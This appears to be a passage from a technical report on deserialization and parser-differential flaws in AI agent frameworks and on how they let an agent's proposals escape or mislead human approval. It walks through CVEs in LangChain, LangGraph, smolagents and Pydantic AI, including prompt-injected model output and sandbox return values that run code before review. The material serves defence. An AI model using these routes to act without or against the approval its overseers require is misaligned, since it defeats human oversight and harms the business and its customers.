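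Microsoft went further with BinaryFormatter, the corresponding reader in .NET. It concluded that developers couldn't make BinaryFormatter safe for untrusted data and withdrew it in stages, beginning with warnings in 2020. In .NET 9, released in November 2024, the methods still exist but always fail with an error. Developers who can't yet move their old data can install an unsupported package that restores the old behaviour. Microsoft also provides a decoder that reads the format's contents without creating the objects they describe, so a program can inspect an old file before deciding what to build.

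Removal takes more work at first, since someone has to rewrite every program that used the reader, but later developers can't then enable the reader by forgetting a setting. American policy is also moving toward removal. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wants software makers to eliminate recurring weaknesses at the source instead of leaving defenders to deal with them.

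### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist names the classes that a reader must refuse, and an allowlist names the only ones it may create. The difference is easiest to see with sets. Let G be the set of classes that could do harm in a particular program. A blocklist B is sufficient only if it contains every member of G. An allowlist A is sufficient if it contains no member of G. (This simplifies a little, because some classes are harmful only together.)

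A developer verifying an allowlist of three classes has to understand only those classes and how they interact, but verifying a blocklist requires knowing all of G, which means examining every class in every installed library. Installing another library may enlarge G and make the blocklist inadequate without any visible sign, whereas the allowlist excludes the new classes automatically.

Allowlists and blocklists also fail differently. If a developer leaves a necessary class off an allowlist, the program stops working and somebody complains, whereas a gadget left off a blocklist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it. We should therefore expect blocklists to need repeated additions, as with Oracle's repeated fixes and Jackson's long list of blocked classes.

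Allowlists can also fail. MITRE recommends them but warns that they are not sufficient alone, because researchers keep discovering new gadgets. In one of the real cases it lists, the dangerous class was one the developers had assumed they could trust. The 2022 Java study likewise describes both kinds of list as fallible because nobody knows all the gadgets in Java's libraries. Unknown gadgets are a much greater problem for a blocklist, however, since they matter for an allowlist only if they are among the permitted classes. A short allowlist of simple classes is therefore fairly strong protection, but one that permits whole packages may be little better than a blocklist.

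Firewalls that look for known attack patterns in web traffic are also blocklists. MITRE rates them moderately effective and suggests them mainly for emergencies or as an extra layer of defense. When hosting companies set up temporary protections against the React flaw, the React team told developers not to rely on them and to update immediately.

### The inference to agents

The argument from this history to AI agents has four premises:

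1. An object-building reader lets the contents of a message influence which code runs.
2. Some of that code can run before anyone can check the finished object.
3. An agent's proposals are untrusted input.
4. Some systems load proposals, or checkpoints that contain them, with object-building readers.

If all four are true, a proposal in those systems could cause harm before a reviewer has decided anything, or after the reviewer has approved something else. An accurate display of the finished object wouldn't prevent this.

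The cases from Rails to React amply support the first two premises. The fourth premise is true of some systems, as vulnerabilities in agent frameworks show, but it depends on the system. The argument doesn't apply to an agent whose tool calls go through a plain JSON parser to a fixed set of functions, at least until something saves and reloads the agent's state.

The third premise, that the model's output is untrusted, is more controversial. A customer's email can influence what the model writes, so the shop can't assume more about a proposal than it could about the emails behind it. Calling the output untrusted may seem excessive, since the shop chose the model, wrote its instructions, and sees it produce sensible refunds all day. But in security, "untrusted" describes what the receiving program can safely assume about a message, whatever the sender's character.

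The review is further evidence for the premise. A company that holds proposals for approval has decided that the model shouldn't be able to carry them out alone. If the company's software runs code from a proposal while loading it, the model can act without the approval the company meant to require. An object-building reader adds little to what an agent can do if the agent may already run any command without approval.

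The argument fails if a company reviews proposals only to catch honest mistakes, such as 1024 for 1042, because a model is very unlikely to name a gadget and fill in its fields by mistake. It holds only if someone may have deliberately shaped the proposal, either an outsider whose text reached the model or a model with an aim of its own. The first possibility is enough for agents that read email or web pages.

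Most attackers in the historical cases were outsiders, and a critic could object that most of these cases also had no reviewer. But the readers' vulnerabilities didn't depend on the attacker being an outsider, and recent cases include insiders. GCVE's entry for CVE-2026-47168 describes one in EspoCRM, a program for managing customer records. An administrator could store serialized data in the settings of a background task, and the application later deserialized it without restricting the classes. This resembles a checkpoint, in that one part of a system writes data that another part later loads and trusts.

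RELATE, a program for running university courses, is even more like an agent. According to GCVE's entry for CVE-2026-47161, its background workers accepted pickled messages from anyone who could reach the message queue. A student with an ordinary account could reach it because the sandbox where RELATE ran code had no network isolation. Many agents also write code that runs in a sandbox, and they would have the same weakness if the sandbox had a similar connection to a trusted worker.

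These cases show that insiders can exploit such readers, but not how often a language model would try, because none of them involved a model acting on its own initiative. The speed of the attacks on React reflects the motives of human criminals, so it is a poor basis for estimating how likely an agent is to attempt one.

No person examined the requests, but many programs checked them automatically. Java code commonly reads an object and then confirms that it belongs to the expected class, and MITRE's Python example checks a signature. Neither check protects the program, because both happen after loading. Even a careful human reviewer would be too late if they saw only the loaded result.

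A reviewer who examined the raw message before anything loaded it would be better placed to catch an attack. Someone who knew Rails well could have refused a request after seeing that it labelled a value as YAML. A well-designed agent system differs from those cases in this respect, so the objection is partly right. But the system must keep the message unloaded until the reviewer decides, and it must show the reviewer the part that chooses the classes.

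## Agent frameworks that rebuild objects from stored data

Developers usually use a framework to handle an agent's messages. The framework saves the proposal and other data, such as conversation history, cached results, event logs and paused runs that await a reviewer. When it loads this data, it must distinguish plain values from instructions to rebuild an object. Since November 2025, researchers have reported errors in how LangChain, LangGraph and smolagents make this distinction. Another framework, Pydantic AI, had a flaw with a different cause, which could make a server run tool calls that its model had never made.

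### A reserved key in ordinary JSON

Like the JSON libraries that use `$type`, an agent framework can reserve a key to mark a dictionary (a set of named values in braces) as an object to rebuild. Suppose the refund shop's software has a class named `Money`. Its writer could save 40 dollars like this:

```json
{"@class": "Money", "amount": 40, "currency": "USD"}
```

The reader builds an object whenever it finds a dictionary with the key `@class`, and leaves every other dictionary alone.

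This works until someone else's data contains the same key. Suppose the shop accepts structured notes with each order, and a customer sends a note identical to the dictionary above. The shop's software receives the note as a plain dictionary, and the writer copies it into the file unchanged. When the reader loads the file, it turns the note into a `Money` object. That object does no harm, but the customer has chosen which class the shop's server instantiates.

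Improving the reader can't solve this problem. Let w be the writer and r the reader. The shop wants r(w(v)) = v for every value v, so that loading always returns what it saved. But if o is a real `Money` object and u is the customer's dictionary, then w(o) = w(u). The reader receives the same text for both, so it must return the same result, which will be wrong for one of them. Only the writer can prevent this, by producing different text for the two values.

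The usual way to do that is escaping, which means marking data that would otherwise look like part of the format. JSON does this inside strings, where a quotation mark becomes `\"` so that it doesn't end the string. For a reserved key, the writer can wrap the customer's dictionary in another one:

```json
{"@plain": {"@class": "Money", "amount": 40, "currency": "USD"}}
```

The reader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as data, without building anything. The writer then has to wrap any dictionary that contains `@plain` as well, or the reader would strip a wrapper that belonged to the customer's own data. (JSON writes a backslash as two backslashes for the same reason.)

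A missing escape is hard to detect later because the shop's own writer produced the file. The file would pass a check that it came from the shop and that nobody has altered it since.

### LangChain's missing escape

LangChain, a framework for applications built on language models, uses the reserved key `lc` to mark its own objects in stored data. Its functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` write objects, and `load()` and `loads()` read them back. Until December 2025, the writing functions didn't escape dictionaries that already contained `lc`, so the reading functions could load a user's data as a LangChain object. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces the maintainers' advisory on this flaw, CVE-2025-68664.

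Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, describes the cause as "the absence of code". The writing functions lacked a step, which others had missed for two and a half years. The researcher had been auditing the reading functions, where deserialization flaws usually are, and also took some time to notice the omission.

An attacker could deliver the malicious data through a model's reply, without sending the application a serialized file. A reply contains structured fields besides its text, and the maintainers say model output can influence `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. They consider these fields the most common route. Text in an email or a web page causes the model to produce a dictionary with the reserved key in one of them. The framework saves the field, then loads it again while streaming the agent's progress to a log or a screen.

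The consequences depended on what the reader would rebuild. One kind of `lc` dictionary stands for a secret, and by default the reader would replace it with the value of an environment variable, where servers often keep passwords and access keys. Other `lc` dictionaries stand for objects. An attacker could use them to create objects of classes from LangChain's trusted packages and choose the arguments, and some of those classes make network calls or access files as soon as a program creates an object. A check already excluded classes outside those packages, so the reader was much more limited than pickle's. Cyata found that an object loaded this way could run arbitrary code if the application later used it to fill in a template, but didn't find a way to run code through loading alone.

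The advisory lists twelve affected uses. In two of them, the developer calls the serialization functions directly, either by using `load()` or `loads()` on untrusted data or by writing untrusted data with `dumps()` or `dumpd()` and then loading it. The streaming functions `astream_log()` and version 1 of `astream_events()` wrote and loaded data internally, as did `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, which keeps track of a conversation. The other seven load data such as stored documents, cached replies, saved chats and shared components from LangChain's online hub. A developer could therefore be exposed without calling a serialization function.

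LangChain fixed the writer, which now wraps plain dictionaries containing `lc`. It also changed three defaults in the reader:

- A new parameter, `allowed_objects`, limits loading to classes from LangChain's core package unless the developer permits others.
- The setting `secrets_from_env`, which lets the reader fetch secrets from environment variables, went from on to off.
- A new validator blocks templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code.

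Escaping alone would be enough for new files. The stricter defaults also help with data saved before the upgrade, which may still contain unescaped dictionaries.

OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the first patched versions. Cyata submitted its report on December 4, and the advisory and patches followed within three weeks. LangChain's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

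The first repair was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes a vulnerability from May 2026, with a severity score of 8.2, in some of the same streaming and history functions. These still loaded data with an allowlist that covered every class LangChain can serialize, far more than they needed. The release that fixed this also corrected an error in how the framework recognized secrets, which had let some dictionaries avoid the new escaping. An application was exposed only if it accepted structured input such as JSON and passed nested dictionaries to LangChain. An application that first reduced each request to a plain string was probably safe.

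In their current guidance, which Corgea reproduces, the maintainers advise developers to use `load()` and `loads()` only on trusted data, and never as general parsers for tool inputs or chat messages. They also plan to require callers to specify which objects a program may rebuild.

At the shop, the clerk who reviews the 40-dollar refund sees the function's name and arguments but not the reply's metadata. A streaming function may save and reload that metadata before the clerk has answered, and refusing the refund wouldn't undo whatever the loading had done.

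### How LangGraph loads saved runs

LangGraph saves its checkpoints with a component called `JsonPlusSerializer`. It normally writes msgpack, a compact binary format that resembles JSON but lets applications add their own types. Three vulnerabilities in this component have quite different requirements for an attack, although they look similar in a list of advisories.

CVE-2025-64439, from November 2025, was a flaw in how the serializer handled values that msgpack couldn't encode. It saved them in a JSON mode instead, so the contents of the saved state could determine which reader loaded it. The JSON reader rebuilt custom objects without restricting which ones, and loading such a checkpoint could run arbitrary functions, according to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), which lists a score of 7.4 for the flaw. An attacker didn't need access to the database if the application saved untrusted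 data in a checkpoint, as a support agent routinely does with customers' messages. Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint package restricted the JSON reader to an allowlist and deprecated saving in that mode.

The flaw published in February 2026, CVE-2026-27794, also involved a fallback, but in an optional cache. LangGraph can store the result of a step, such as looking up how much of an order is still refundable, so that it needn't repeat the work. Before version 4.0.0, if msgpack failed on a cached value, the cache could store the value as a pickle and unpickle it later. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) lists three preconditions: the developer must have enabled a cache, at least one step must use it, and the attacker must be able to write to it directly. An attacker might have that access if the cache were on a server with weak authentication or one shared with other services. The flaw has a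 severity score of 6.6, and the fix turned the pickle fallback off by default.

CVE-2026-28277, from March 2026, does not depend on a fallback. LangGraph's msgpack reader can itself rebuild Python objects from types named in the data, which is one way the code execution in LangChain's warning about the checkpoint database could happen. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), only attackers who can already write to the checkpoint store can exploit the flaw, which has a severity score of 6.8.

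Public records conflict on whether a patch exists. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), last modified on October 28, 2026, still contains the sentence "No known patch is public." The maintainers' advisory and GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) both list LangGraph 1.0.10 as the fixed version. The maintainers wrote the fix, so their account is more authoritative, and OSV's sentence is probably left over from an early draft of the record.

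The patch added an allowlist for msgpack types, but developers have to turn on its strict mode themselves. LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*, the reference page for the setting, explains that by default the reader logs a warning about an unregistered type and then builds the object anyway. This was still the default in the release of November 14, 2026. LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026) warns that "the serializer allows any Python type found in checkpoint data" and tells developers of new applications to enable strict mode or supply their own list.

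In strict mode, the reader rebuilds only objects of a few standard types, such as dates and decimal numbers, and of the classes that LangGraph finds in the agent's declared state. According to the advisory, LangGraph may skip this check, with a warning, for storage components that can't accept the list of allowed types, and a developer's own unpacking code can override the check.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) records a change in version 4.1.1 that further restricted the JSON reader, because the reader could still rebuild more than an application expected if someone altered the stored bytes. The change slightly reduced compatibility. Some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries instead of the objects they used to hold, so a run paused long ago might not resume properly. Compatibility problems like this help to explain why maintainers are reluctant to make strict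 loading the default.

Like LangGraph, the agent framework Apache Burr lets stored data name a class. One of its loading functions takes the class's module name from the saved data. Apache Burr's *Serialization & Deserialization* recommends an allowlist in case someone compromises the storage, and the framework warns developers who load data without one.

### Why a sandbox doesn't contain a returned value

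Agents in smolagents, a Hugging Face library, write their actions as Python code instead of JSON tool calls. Running this code on the shop's own server would be risky, so smolagents can send it to a remote sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. An early version of the documentation page *Secure code execution* describes one such service as "making it impossible for the code to affect your local environment."

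The program on the shop's server, the host, still has to receive the code's result, such as the total price of the broken items in order 1042. smolagents used pickle to exchange values with the sandbox, and the host unpickled what it received. This vulnerability is CVE-2025-14931, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) gives it the maximum score of 10.

A sandbox limits what a process can do while it runs inside. It can keep the agent's code away from the host's files and passwords, but it has to let the return value out, since the host asked for it. What happens next depends on how the host reads the bytes:

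1. The agent's code finishes in the sandbox and produces some bytes.
2. The sandbox sends the bytes to the host.
3. If the host parses them as JSON, it gets a number, a string or some other plain value.
4. If the host unpickles them, the pickle machine runs on the host, with the host's permissions, and calls whatever functions the bytes name.

In the earlier example of the fraction 3/4, step 4 would make the host call `Fraction(3, 4)`. That call is harmless, but code in the sandbox determined it. In the notation used for match, the sandbox limits the effect e(x, s) only when s is the state of the sandbox, but unpickling happens in the state of the host.

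The danger is mainly in the host unpickling data from the sandbox. When the host sends a pickle to the sandbox, a more trusted program is supplying instructions to an environment built to run untrusted code, so an attacker has little to gain. The host therefore needs to receive the sandbox's results in a plain data format.

This flaw matters for review because a sandbox is often the reason an agent's action doesn't need approval. A company may require approval for refunds but let the agent run calculations freely, because it assumes that code in the sandbox can't affect anything outside it. With this flaw, an unreviewed calculation could have affected the host.

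Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, describes the disclosure in *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025). It submitted its findings to an outside bug bounty programme on December 9, 2025. The programme rejected the report as out of scope the next day, and Hugging Face then closed it as a duplicate of another report. Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on December 18 with no fix to recommend.

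A fix came almost five months later in *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), released on May 14. According to Aikido's *smolagents is vulnerable to Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026), every value now carries a prefix that identifies it as safe data or as a pickle. The library rejects values with no prefix and refuses pickles by default. GitLab's entry still listed no solution a month after the release, so developers who relied on that database alone could have missed the fix.

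Hugging Face's current documentation, *Python code executors*, confirms that pickle is off by default for all remote executors. The library raises an error if an object has no safe JSON form. Developers can turn pickle back on, but Hugging Face advises this only if they "fully trust the execution environment". People mostly use sandboxes for code they don't trust, so few could meet that condition.

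### Tool calls the model never made

Pydantic AI, another Python framework for agents, had a flaw in July 2026 that did not involve a deserializer that builds objects. Many chat interfaces keep the conversation in the user's browser and send the whole history, including the model's earlier tool calls and their results, to the server with each new message. If a call has no result yet, the server may treat it as unfinished and run it, so a user could edit the history to make the server run a call that the model never made.

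Pydantic AI guards against this with `sanitize_messages`, a function that removes unresolved tool calls from client-supplied history. OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026) explains that in some versions the function chose which message to inspect before it had finished removing others. It could then inspect the wrong message and miss a forged call, and the server would run the tool named in that call with the client's arguments. Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fixed the flaw, which has a score of 6.5.

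The official record classifies this as a failure of authorization, which is a useful distinction because the server read the message correctly but misidentified the caller. A forged call to `refund_order` has the right types and fields, so it would pass any schema or class allowlist that a genuine call passes.

Tools that required explicit approval didn't run automatically through this flaw. Applications that placed their checks around the request to the model were most at risk, because a forged call skips both the model's turn and those checks. This supports OpenAI's advice to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect, where every call has to pass it.

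Client-supplied history has caused other vulnerabilities in Pydantic AI. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) describes how web addresses in a submitted history could make the server send requests inside its own network. In Docker's *CVE-2026-54249*, the server passed on file references from the history without validating them, so a client could read files that only the application should have been able to open.

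### Who must control which bytes

The cases are easier to compare by what an attacker needs before the attack. The scores come from the records named above. LangGraph's score of 7.4 is based on a newer version of the scoring system, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Vulnerability | What the attacker must control | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, CVE-2025-14931 | The bytes that come back from the sandbox | 10 | Pickle off by default |
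| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | A structured field that the application saves and reloads, including some fields of a model's reply | 9.3 | Writer escapes the reserved key; stricter loading defaults |
| LangGraph, CVE-2025-64439 | Data that the application saves in a checkpoint | 7.4 | Allowlist for the JSON reader; saving in JSON mode deprecated |
| LangGraph, CVE-2026-28277 | The stored bytes of a checkpoint | 6.8 | Optional strict mode; a warning by default |
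| LangGraph, CVE-2026-27794 | The stored bytes of a cache | 6.6 | Pickle fallback off by default |
| Pydantic AI, CVE-2026-65975 | The message history that a client submits | 6.5 | Corrected clean-up of the history |

The scores differ largely because of the access an attacker needs. The checkpoint flaw scores 6.8 and the LangChain flaw 9.3, even though running arbitrary code from an altered checkpoint is worse than most of what the LangChain flaw allowed. An attacker needed no privileges to exploit the LangChain flaw, but must already have high privileges to alter a checkpoint. If a company's checkpoint store is easier to reach than the scorers assumed, the checkpoint flaw is more serious there than a 6.8.

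The cases also differ in whether the model could supply the bytes. In smolagents, the model writes the code that runs in the sandbox, so a model that had an aim of its own, or that had read a malicious web page, would have had everything it needed for an attack. LangChain's maintainers list model output as one route for an attack. The model's text also goes into LangGraph's checkpoints, so it could have played a part in exploiting the first LangGraph flaw. The other two LangGraph flaws require direct access to storage, which a model doesn't ordinarily have. An agent with a general database tool might have it if its tools and checkpoints use the same database account, so separate accounts would be an easy precaution.

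None of these records describes a reviewer who approved one action while another ran. LangChain's maintainers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the checkpoint flaw, and the other records describe what an attacker could do but don't report an attack. Most of the flaws would have bypassed a reviewer rather than deceived one, because the code would have run during logging or loading without displaying anything for the reviewer to misread. These records are good evidence that agent frameworks have loaded untrusted data unsafely, but they can't show how often this has undermined an approval.

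### How much protection a stored approval needs

LangChain's maintainers call the checkpoint flaws a matter of defence in depth, an extra layer of protection for when another has already failed. They argue that an attacker who can rewrite a production database has usually caused a serious incident already. They accept that the flaws could make it considerably worse, because code that runs inside the application can reach its passwords and cloud accounts. But they knew of no practical way to exploit the flaws in existing deployments. Their view is reasonable for a chatbot whose checkpoints contain only conversations.

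Researchers at Check Point, a security company, found that an attacker didn't always need prior write access to the checkpoint store. LangGraph's function for retrieving past checkpoints had an injection flaw, in which a database treats a user's input as part of a command. By combining this flaw with CVE-2026-28277, the researchers could make the application load a forged checkpoint and run code from it. The combination worked only in applications that passed users' search filters to that function and stored checkpoints in SQLite or Redis. LangChain has patched the injection flaw, and its own hosted platform wasn't vulnerable to the combination. The argument that an attacker must already have access therefore holds only if the code around the store has no flaws that let an attacker influence what the database returns.

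The maintainers' argument is weakest when the store holds approvals. A database administrator may be authorized to edit the checkpoint table but not to issue refunds, and the review was supposed to keep those permissions separate. The administrator could use ordinary write access to change a refund, without any earlier, more serious breach.

Such an administrator could change the saved amount from 40 dollars to 400 after the clerk had seen it. LangGraph's strict mode wouldn't prevent this, because the altered checkpoint would still contain only permitted types. The maintainers advise developers to treat checkpoint stores as "integrity-sensitive" and restrict who can write to them, which reduces the number of people who could make the change. But the executor still could not detect that the refund it loaded differed from the one the clerk approved.

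## One message read differently by two programs

Even if the shop locks down its checkpoint database, it could still pay a different refund from the one the clerk approved. The program that displays the proposal to the clerk and the program that pays the refund each parse the proposal, and they may get different results from the same bytes.

A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same message and get different values. Let p be the screen's parser and q the executor's. For most messages x, p(x) = q(x). When p(x) ≠ q(x), the screen can describe p(x) accurately while the executor correctly carries out q(x). Match then fails even though neither program has malfunctioned.

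Unlike the flaws in pickle and similar formats, a parser differential doesn't involve code that runs during reading. Both parsers may return only plain numbers and strings, so an allowlist of classes would block nothing. Each parser can also be correct by its own rules, so there may be no bug to fix in either.

### What the JSON standard leaves open

Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the current internet standard for JSON, writes that the names within an object "SHOULD be unique". In such standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, while MUST marks a requirement. So this is legal JSON:

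```json
{"amount_usd": "refund in US dollars", "amount_usd": 40}
```

Some developers repeat a name deliberately. Bishop Fox, a security company, has found JSON in which the first of two identical names holds a comment and the second holds the real value. This works with a parser that keeps the last value, here 40, but a parser that keeps the first would return the comment. According to Bray, many parsers report only the last pair, while others report an error or return every pair, so the behaviour of software that receives such an object is "unpredictable".

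Bishop Fox also compared 49 JSON parsers. Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025) lists the seven that keep the first value when a name is repeated. None of the seven is the most common parser in its programming language, so two popular parsers will usually handle a repeated name the same way, and a developer who tests only those may never notice the problem.

The disagreement goes back to JSON's early definitions. In *JSON Lesson* (2013), Tim Bray, who later edited the JSON standard, counted three. One didn't mention repeated names, another recommended against them, and in the JavaScript standard's definition, later values overwrote earlier ones. Bray had just learned that repeated names were legal, and asked developers not to use them.

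The standard also lets each parser limit the range and precision of numbers. Many programs store every JSON number as a double, a 64-bit floating-point format that is exact for integers only up to a certain size. According to Bray, such programs will agree exactly on integers from −(2^53 − 1) to 2^53 − 1, or 9007199254740991. An integer outside this range is still valid JSON, but a parser may change its value.

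I-JSON ("Internet JSON") is a stricter version of JSON that closes some of these gaps. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) forbids repeated names and compares names after decoding any escaped characters, so two spellings of one name count as a repetition. For large numbers, it only warns that a sender can't expect the receiver to treat them as exact, and recommends putting them in strings. Receivers may reject messages that break the rules, and a protocol built on I-JSON can require them to.

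A program that handles approvals should refuse any field it doesn't recognize. In I-JSON, Bray suggests that programs ignore such fields, so that protocols can grow without breaking older software. But if the shop adds a `currency` field and updates only the executor, an older review page that ignores unknown fields would leave the currency off the clerk's screen.

### An order number that changes by one

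Suppose the shop's order numbers have grown very long, and the agent proposes this refund:

```json
{"name": "refund_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 9007199254740993, "amount_usd": 40}}
```

The executor is a Python program, and Python reads JSON integers exactly. The review page runs in a browser, where JavaScript's standard parser stores numbers as doubles. A double has 53 significant binary digits, enough to represent every integer up to 2^53, or 9007199254740992. Between 2^53 and 2^54, it can represent only even integers, so an odd integer is rounded to one of the two even integers next to it. Both are equally close, and the usual rule picks the one whose last stored binary digit is 0.

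| Integer in the message | Value in a reader that uses doubles |
|---|---|
| 9007199254740991 | 9007199254740991 |
| 9007199254740992 | 9007199254740992 |
| 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 |
| 9007199254740994 | 9007199254740994 |
| 9007199254740995 | 9007199254740996 |

The clerk sees a request to refund order 9007199254740992, looks it up, finds a broken lamp and approves. The executor refunds order 9007199254740993, which may belong to somebody else. The page gives no warning, because its parser normally rounds such a number. jsonyard's *Why your JSON IDs are wrong* demonstrates the same rounding in JavaScript.

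The page also violates the first condition for match, because proposals to refund the two orders look identical on the screen but have different effects. The safe range ends at 9007199254740991 for the same reason, even though a double can hold the next integer exactly. Both 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become 9007199254740992 when stored as doubles, so the stored value doesn't show which one the message contained.

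A schema wouldn't help, since both order numbers are integers. Sending the number as a string, `"9007199254740993"`, solves the problem because both parsers then keep every digit, as long as the programs that use it don't convert it back into a double.

A double can store a small order number like 1042 exactly, but many systems issue 64-bit identifiers of up to 19 digits. Above about 4.6 quintillion, a double can hold only every 1,024th integer.

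The developer cuihaoleo found a real case while testing OpenAI's agent toolkit. *Traces dashboard shows big integer arguments incorrectly in tool calling traces* describes an agent with a tool that adds two integers. The tool received 10000000000000001 exactly, but OpenAI's dashboard, which shows developers what an agent has done, displayed a different number. In a second test the first argument was even, and this time the dashboard displayed the wrong sum. The dashboard is a log, so nobody approved anything based on it, but a person still read an argument that the tool had never received, without any attacker being involved.

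### CouchDB and the repeated `roles`

CouchDB is a database that stores JSON documents, including its user accounts. Each account has a `roles` field that determines what the user may do, and the role `_admin` makes the user an administrator. Users aren't allowed to assign roles to themselves, so CouchDB checks an account document before it accepts the write.

CouchDB contained two JSON parsers, one based on JavaScript and one on Erlang, the language in which its developers wrote most of the database. Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) describes what happened when a document contained `roles` twice:

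1. CouchDB used the second value to decide whether to allow the write.
2. Once it had stored the account, it used the first value to decide what the new user could do.

A person without administrator rights could therefore create an account that had them. The check worked properly on the value it received, and both parsers handled the repetition in ways the JSON standard allows. The flaw was that CouchDB used one parser's result to authorize the account and the other's to determine its rights. Similarly, a clerk who approves a refund from a review page sees one program's reading of the request, while the program that issues the refund may read it differently.

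Max Justicz discovered the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017). The developers released corrected versions a week before publishing the details. Touzet (2017) forwarded their announcement in *Apache CouchDB CVE-2017-12635 and CVE-2017-12636*. It also covers a second flaw, which Touzet found while investigating the first. The second flaw let database administrators run commands on the server by changing settings that named programs for CouchDB to launch. Together, the two flaws let an ordinary user do the same.

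Justicz suspected that npm's main registry, which distributes JavaScript packages, had been vulnerable. npm replied that it had kept its user accounts in a different database since early 2015. Two of its copying services did have the flaw until npm patched them, but nobody could publish packages through those.

The fix made the Erlang parser keep the last value, as the JavaScript parser already did. Both parsers in CouchDB then read a document with two `roles` fields the same way, but other programs could still read it differently. *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (2025), from Go's developers, cites the CouchDB flaw as a reason for a parser to reject repeated names by default.

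### A valid signature for the wrong content

Parser differentials still cause serious vulnerabilities. SAML is a standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. The service that holds the account sends a signed XML message with the user's name through the user's own browser, so the receiving service has to check the signature. Many Ruby applications use a library named ruby-saml for this check.

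In November 2024, GitHub was considering the ruby-saml library for its own logins. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, one of the company's researchers and an outside researcher, ahacker1, both noticed that the library used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, while verifying a single signature. Each then found a way to make the parsers read the same message differently. The flaws, which were assigned CVE-2025-25291 and CVE-2025-25292, let anyone who held one validly signed message from an organization log in as any of its users.

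A SAML signature covers a small block of data containing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the statement about the user. The library must confirm that the signature matches the block and that the hash in the block matches the statement. Because ruby-saml took some of these pieces from one parser and some from the other, it could check the signature on one block and then use a hash from another. Both checks could then succeed even though the signature didn't cover the hash used to check the statement.

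GitHub points out that the library would have been safe from this attack, even with two parsers, if it had taken the hash from the block whose signature it had just verified. This is a useful rule for approvals too. A program should act on the value it checked instead of looking it up again in the original message.

Eight days after the first report, GitHub's researcher found the second flaw, which defeated the fixes then planned for the first. The maintainer considered removing one parser, but that would have broken programs that relied on it, so the version released in March 2025 kept both. In December, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) recorded that the fix for one of the flaws was incomplete in version 1.12.4, an update to the older release series. Version 1.18.0 was not affected.

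### Disagreements between an agent's own components

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between AI applications and outside tools. A company can place a policy program between the agent and the tool to inspect each call. Both the policy program and the tool's software then parse the message.

OSV's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) describes a flaw in the protocol's toolkit for the programming language Go. The protocol requires exact field names, but the toolkit broke this rule by relying on Go's standard parser, which ignores differences in capitalization. A policy program that looked for exact names could have missed a field that the toolkit accepted. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as an "Interpretation Conflict",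 a separate type from unsafe deserialization (CWE-502).

I-JSON's ban on repeated names wouldn't have prevented the flaw, because names that differ in their capitals count as different names.

The toolkit's developers switched to another parser in version 1.3.1. Three weeks after the first record, OSV's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026) reported that the new parser also matched names too loosely, though in a different way. Version 1.4.1 corrected this. In May 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) described a related flaw in Envoy AI Gateway, which could read a tool call differently from an earlier checker and pass on a rewritten version.

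None of these three records describes an attack, but they show that replacing a parser can remove one mismatch between programs and introduce another. A company therefore has to retest the whole chain after each update.

### Commands and queries inside JSON

Even if every parser agrees about the JSON, a string inside it may be a shell command, like the earlier `date`, and the shell has its own grammar. Suppose an agent asks to print a file of notes about an order:

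```json
{"command": "cat order notes.txt"}
```

Any JSON parser will return the same 19 characters for `command`. The executor gives them to a shell, which splits the command at the spaces and runs `cat`, a program that prints files, with two file names, `order` and `notes.txt`. If the agent meant a single file named `order notes.txt`, it will get an error or the wrong text. A clerk might easily read the command as the agent did, with one file name.

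The executor parses the JSON with q, then parses the resulting command with r. What it does depends on r(q(x)), but a screen that prints the command string shows only q(x). The reviewer has to parse that string mentally, following the rules of the particular shell that the executor uses.

SQL queries can have the same problem. The expression `45/2` gives 22 in PostgreSQL, which drops the remainder when it divides integers, and 22.5 in MySQL. If a checking program tested a refund of half a $45 payment on one database and the executor ran it on the other, the two amounts would differ by 50 cents, even with identical JSON and SQL.

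Web addresses and requests also have grammars, and agent gateways often build them from a tool call's arguments. The Agentic AI Foundation describes research on four gateways, Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla, which were written in different languages with different web libraries. In all four, an argument could change parts of the request other than the value it was meant to fill in. Agentgateway's fix encodes each value so that it can't be parsed as address syntax, much like the escaping that LangChain's serializer lacked. The fix also accepts only the headers (labelled lines of extra information in a request) that the tool's description declares.

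For commands, the executor can often do without the shell. The agent supplies the program and its arguments separately:

```json
{"program": "cat", "arguments": ["order notes.txt"]}
```

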